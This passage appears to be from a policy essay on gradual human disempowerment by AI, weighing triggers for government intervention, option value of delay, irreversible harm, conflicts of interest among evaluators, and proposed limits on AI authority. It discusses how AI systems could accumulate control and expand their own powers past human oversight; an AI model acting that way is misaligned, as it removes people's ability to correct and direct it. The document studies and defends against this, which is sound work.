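One much faster measure in the draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, which could hold the situation steady while the slower measures came into force. Such orders would work against a dangerous new model but would do less against gradual disempowerment, because companies and ministries could keep handing decisions to the models they already had.

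AI companies have proposed triggers too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, November 2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) becomes relative to people. It also proposes a series of capability thresholds, each of which developers should pass only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

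That criticism is too harsh on the second proposal, which does attach a condition to each threshold. But the first proposal's limits are supposed to evolve, and a developer that can revise a limit when it reaches it has not agreed to anything beforehand. Capability thresholds also measure what AI can do, whereas the imaginary country loses control because its officials retire, so it could pass its point of no return during a decade in which AI did not improve.

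### The option value of delay

A government gives something up each time an action trigger goes off, so it needs a reason to act before it knows that the danger is real. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher supplied one in 1974. They considered whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to loggers when nobody yet knows how much people will value the forest later. If the authorities preserve it, they can still log it in ten years, but they cannot reverse a decision to log it now. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

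Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. There are two periods, and the uncertainty disappears at the start of the second. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the benefits in each period, with 1 for developing the land and 0 for preserving it. The expected values of developing now and of waiting are

*V*(now) = *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1)]

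*V*(wait) = *B*₁(0) + E[max(*B*₂(0), *B*₂(1))],

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Someone who waits can pick the better choice after learning which it is. An analyst who ignores this will average the benefits of each choice first and then pick the larger average, which gives a lower figure or at best the same one. The difference is the option value:

E[max(*B*₂(0), *B*₂(1))] − max(E[*B*₂(0)], E[*B*₂(1)]).

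Suppose a country could hand its courts to AI permanently. Faster trials would be worth 10 in the first period. By the second period, people will know whether the system is fair or biased. A fair system would be worth 60 in that period and a biased one −40, and the two are equally likely. Keeping human judges is worth 0 in both periods.

Handing over the courts now is worth 10 + ½(60) + ½(−40) = 20. Waiting is worth ½(60) + ½(0) = 30, because the country would adopt the system only if it turned out to be fair. An analyst who forgot that the country would learn something by waiting would value waiting at only 10 and recommend the handover. The difference between 30 and 10 is the option value, 20. If faster trials were worth more than 20 in the first period, the country should hand over its courts at once.

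Keeping its options open has option value for the country only if it would know more in the second period than in the first. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption is doubtful for AI, because a country might have to use an automated court to discover that it is biased.

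A trial can solve this problem. If the country permanently automated a tenth of its courts and learned from the results, the expected value would be 1 + ½(60) + ½(−4) = 29, nearly as good as waiting for free information. But the trial would have to reveal how the system behaves at full scale, and a company that expected to win the other nine-tenths would have a strong incentive to make the trial go well.

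Arrow and Fisher's forest stays as it is until somebody decides to cut it down, but in gradual disempowerment, delegation goes on unless somebody stops it. The harm therefore continues while people gather information, as it does with climate change. The judge Richard Posner has argued that modest emission cuts now are like buying an option to slow global warming more cheaply later. Training 1,000 officials a year would likewise give the imaginary country the option to run its own tax office, though it might never need to use it.

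### Sunstein's two senses of irreversible harm

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time moves in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon will never get the afternoon back. Sunstein argues that environmentalists have two narrower ideas in mind.

Sunstein distinguishes two ideas of irreversibility. One is option value, which justifies paying extra to keep choices open. The other is that some things are different in kind from whatever might replace them. When people mourn an extinct species, they mean that the loss is large and also that no sum of money, and no other species, would be the same thing. Sunstein thinks option value fits climate change best and the idea of a unique loss fits extinction best.

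Option value and uniqueness both apply to losing control of AI. Option value helps a government decide how much growth to give up to keep its choices open. Uniqueness is a reason to doubt that growth and control can be measured on a single scale. The example of the courts used such a scale when it assumed that fast enough trials could make up for biased judges. Someone who values self-government for its own sake could reject that assumption without claiming that self-government outweighs everything else. Sunstein acknowledges that uniqueness doesn't recommend any particular policy, so a government would still have to decide how much to spend.

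### What people lose by forgoing AI

Sunstein also warns that every option may cause irreversible losses. A country that gives up coal may build nuclear plants, which carry their own lasting risks. Some investments also can't be recovered. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives the example of fishing boats that owners cannot convert to another use. If the imaginary country trained thousands of officials and never needed them, it would not get its money back.

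The most serious harm from delay would be preventable deaths, which no later policy could reverse. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent one in ten of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths.

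This argument refutes any simple rule that people should always avoid the irreversible choice. But it is much stronger against halting all AI development than against limiting delegation. A country can use AI to search for drugs while people still run its courts, tax office and army. Medical progress and delegation are not completely separate, because a general slowdown in AI would also slow medical research, and hospitals might save more patients by delegating more decisions. But a government could set separate triggers for each service and leave medical research alone.

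Losing control may also be harder to reverse than delaying a cure. A society can still adopt a delayed cure, though too late for those who have died, but after losing control it might never be able to correct any of its other mistakes, including a failure to share the cures.

The other risk of delay is that somebody else may not wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, quotes Amodei's view that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland himself wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

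Lifland's plan has option value, since a country that pauses can start again. Amodei would answer that the country may never recover the lead it gives up during a pause. They disagree about how long the United States could pause without losing its lead and whether China would make a deal, and neither of them can know the answers before somebody tries.

### Weighing early action against late action

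The 5% in the first example was arbitrary. A government can choose its level of risk by comparing the harm from responding too early with the harm from responding too late. Postponing the response by a year avoids a year of expense and lost growth, but adds the chance that the point of no return will fall within that year.

Around year 13.4, that chance is about 2.6% a year, so postponing the response breaks even if losing control would be about 39 times as bad as one year of the response (1/0.026 ≈ 39). A government that accepts a 5% risk is implicitly assuming that ratio. If it thinks losing control would be 1,000 times as bad, it should begin the response by year 4.9 and have it in force by year 7.9.

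This weighs the downsides of acting fairly, but it leaves out the loss of credibility. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions of loss of control will lead people to "cry wolf" over lesser events, which would make everyone more sceptical of the threat. After two unnecessary responses, the public may refuse to support a third. Specifying in advance what to measure and how to respond should limit the damage, because officials could then show that they followed an agreed rule.

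All this concerns a government that announces that it is time to act. Announcing that recovery has become impossible is riskier, because the announcement may be what ends the chance of recovery:

| Announcement | If it comes too early | If it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| It is time to act | The country loses some benefits of AI, and people trust the next warning less | The country loses its chance to recover |
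| Recovery is impossible | People give up control they could have regained | People waste effort they could have spent on living well without control |

### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Many patients remain in a coma after their hearts restart following a cardiac arrest, and doctors can give up on them too soon. If doctors expect severe brain damage, they may advise the family to end life support. If the family agrees, the patient dies, which seems to confirm the prognosis. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours, partly because sedatives and cooling can delay waking.

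In 2016, Jonathan Elmer and colleagues used records from a large North American trial to estimate the effect of not waiting. They studied 4,265 patients who had survived for at least an hour after reaching hospital. Among those who later died there, doctors had withdrawn life support from about a third within 72 hours because they expected a poor neurological outcome. By comparing these patients with similar ones whose treatment had continued, Elmer's team estimated that 26% would have survived if doctors had not stopped so early, and that 16% would have recovered well enough to function. Across the United States, this would mean about 2,300 deaths a year.

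The estimate may be too high. Doctors may have noticed signs of severe damage that the records left out, which would make the two groups less alike than they seemed. But the error would have to be very large to account for the whole effect. In 2001, Kyra Becker and colleagues found a similar problem in patients with bleeding in the brain, where the level of treatment doctors chose was the most important predictor of how patients fared.

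Early withdrawal also makes the mistake hard to discover. Suppose 100 patients have a bad result on some test, and ten of them would recover with treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, they all die. The records then show that nobody with a bad result recovered, and doctors trust the test more. Researchers can get around this by studying places where doctors rarely end life support, such as South Korea before a law on the practice took effect in 2018.

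The same thing could happen with societies. If every town that failed a drill without AI concluded that it was too late and dismissed its remaining staff, no town would recover after a failed drill. Experts would then have seemingly strong evidence that a failed drill marks the point of no return. They could find out whether it does only if some towns kept trying after everyone expected them to fail.

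### "Which we cannot stop at this point"

Some people who build AI already talk as if it were too late. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recalls a developer at one of the big AI companies telling her that "once we achieve superintelligence, which we cannot stop at this point", he could see no alternative to humanity's permanent disempowerment under an AI that he hoped would be kind. He did not want this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

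This is one remark by an unnamed person. Ruxandra Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks, though she writes that she had already found such thinking common there. She believes people hold it sincerely and aren't making a sales pitch. She also notes that being close to a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society.

The developer may be right that he can't stop the work himself, since it would probably continue if he resigned. But if his "we" includes the leading companies and the governments that could regulate them, whether they can stop depends partly on what each believes about the others.

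Suppose a pause works only if at least eight of ten companies join. If each has a 90% chance of joining, independently of the rest, the chance of reaching eight is about 93%. If believing the effort is hopeless lowers each company's chance to 60%, the chance of reaching eight falls to about 17%. Most companies would still be willing to join, but the pause would probably fail, and those who had called it hopeless would seem to have been right. In reality, companies also watch one another, so a few refusals could quickly lead to more.

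Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk from building AI depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement that his company, Anthropic, had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay shows that a leading company can slow down without being forced to, but it is weak evidence that all of them could stop.

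Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. Teslo's developer seems to think people have already walked through it. He might be right, and people who honestly believe a cause is lost should not have to pretend otherwise. But he also has a motive to believe it, because if nobody can stop superintelligence, he need not feel guilty about helping to build it.

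### Who should make the announcement

Transplant medicine has a rule for this kind of conflict. Under the model law on organ donation that American states have adopted in various forms, the doctor who determines that a donor has died may not help remove or transplant the organs. A completely honest surgeon whose patient is dying and needs a liver might still judge a donor dead a little too soon, and the rule addresses this risk without anyone having to judge the surgeon's character.

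An equivalent rule for AI would bar anyone who gains from an announcement from making it. An AI company that sells automated services has an interest in either error. While people can still recover control, it would prefer to hear that it isn't yet time to act. Later, it would benefit from an announcement that resistance is pointless. A finance ministry that relies on taxes from AI companies has similar interests, while a group that raises money by warning about AI has a reason to sound the alarm too soon.

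American policy separates these roles only partly. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of December 2026. The companies would pay these auditors and could replace them. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. The companies would not pay these evaluators, but the evaluators would still answer to an administration that might want the economy to grow before an election.

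Evaluators would be harder to separate fully from AI companies than doctors are from a transplant team, since a hospital usually has plenty of doctors with no connection to the team. Many of the leading experts on advanced AI work for the companies or own shares in them. The evaluators might also need AI tools from the companies they were evaluating.

A government could reduce the danger by requiring less agreement to start the response than to declare recovery impossible. Suppose three independent bodies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding that a line has been crossed. If any one of them could start the response, the chance of a false alarm would be about 27%. If all three had to agree before anyone declared recovery impossible, the chance of a false declaration would be 0.1%. These rules suit the harm each error would do but, as with repeated tests, they work only if the bodies' mistakes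 are unrelated.

The declaration that recovery is impossible could also expire after, say, five years unless the three bodies renewed it. Someone would then have to look again for new means of recovery, and the staff who might use them would have a reason to keep their skills.

### Keeping the hardest decisions to reverse

Some researchers would avoid relying on triggers alone by never giving AI the decisions that people could not undo. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose three limits:

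1. AI has no authority over decisions that would be very costly to reverse, such as using military force, issuing binding court judgments or shutting down critical infrastructure.
2. AI does not directly control critical resources, such as weapons, energy systems, large computing clusters or capital accounts.
3. AI cannot expand its own powers faster than a small fixed rate unless outside reviewers approve.

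The advantage of keeping certain powers out of an AI system's reach is that nobody would have to prove that the system always behaves well, or know where the point of no return lies. Nuclear command systems similarly prevent any one officer from launching a missile.

Shu and Wei back the proposal with a theorem. They measure a system's control by multiplying the number of decisions it makes, their average impact, how widely they take effect, and the share that take effect and that no one outside the system can reverse in practice. They conclude that, under the three limits, an AI system's control always stays below that of the most powerful human institution.

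The theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. In the proof, the limits put a ceiling on the AI system's control, but the only reason given for the ceiling being low enough is that people must still authorise the important decisions. The third limit doesn't guarantee a ceiling, because it restricts how fast the system's powers grow but not their total extent. If those powers grew each year by 2% of their original extent, they would double in 50 years.

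A more practical difficulty is that each decision in a gradual decline can be easy to reverse on its own. Suppose a country has 200 tax offices and could reopen any one of them within six months by borrowing staff from the others. Closing an office is then a minor decision that AI could make under the first limit. After 190 closures, there would be hardly anyone left to borrow. Shu and Wei recognise a similar problem with accidents. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, a system that takes a million such actions has about a 63% chance of causing at least one.

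People may also keep formal authority over a decision without really making it. An official who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Shu and Wei expect competition to push organisations towards this, because human review is slow and expensive. Some decisions also cannot wait for a person. Automatic switches already disconnect faulty power lines within a fraction of a second, and waiting for human approval would make the grid less safe.

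The proposal would work better if it reserved the decisions that remove a way to restore human control, whoever would otherwise make them. These include closing the last training course for tax officials, scrapping the equipment that lets engineers run the grid by hand, and repealing the law that allows ministers to overrule an AI system. Such decisions are rare enough for people to consider properly, and none has to be made in a fraction of a second.

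Governments could adapt a rule from American environmental law. As Sunstein explains, federal agencies must discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve, and courts insist that they do so before making the commitments. A ministry that wanted to automate a service would similarly have to publish how many people could still run the service, how long they would need to take it back, and how many earlier projects had relied on the same people. The statement for the 190th tax office would then differ greatly from the statement for the first, because it would count the earlier projects.

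Competition would create pressure to drop this rule too, and a future government might want to repeal it to save money. A legislature could require two votes for repeal, one before an election and one after it. That would give people time to notice what they were about to give up, and later voters could still change the rule.
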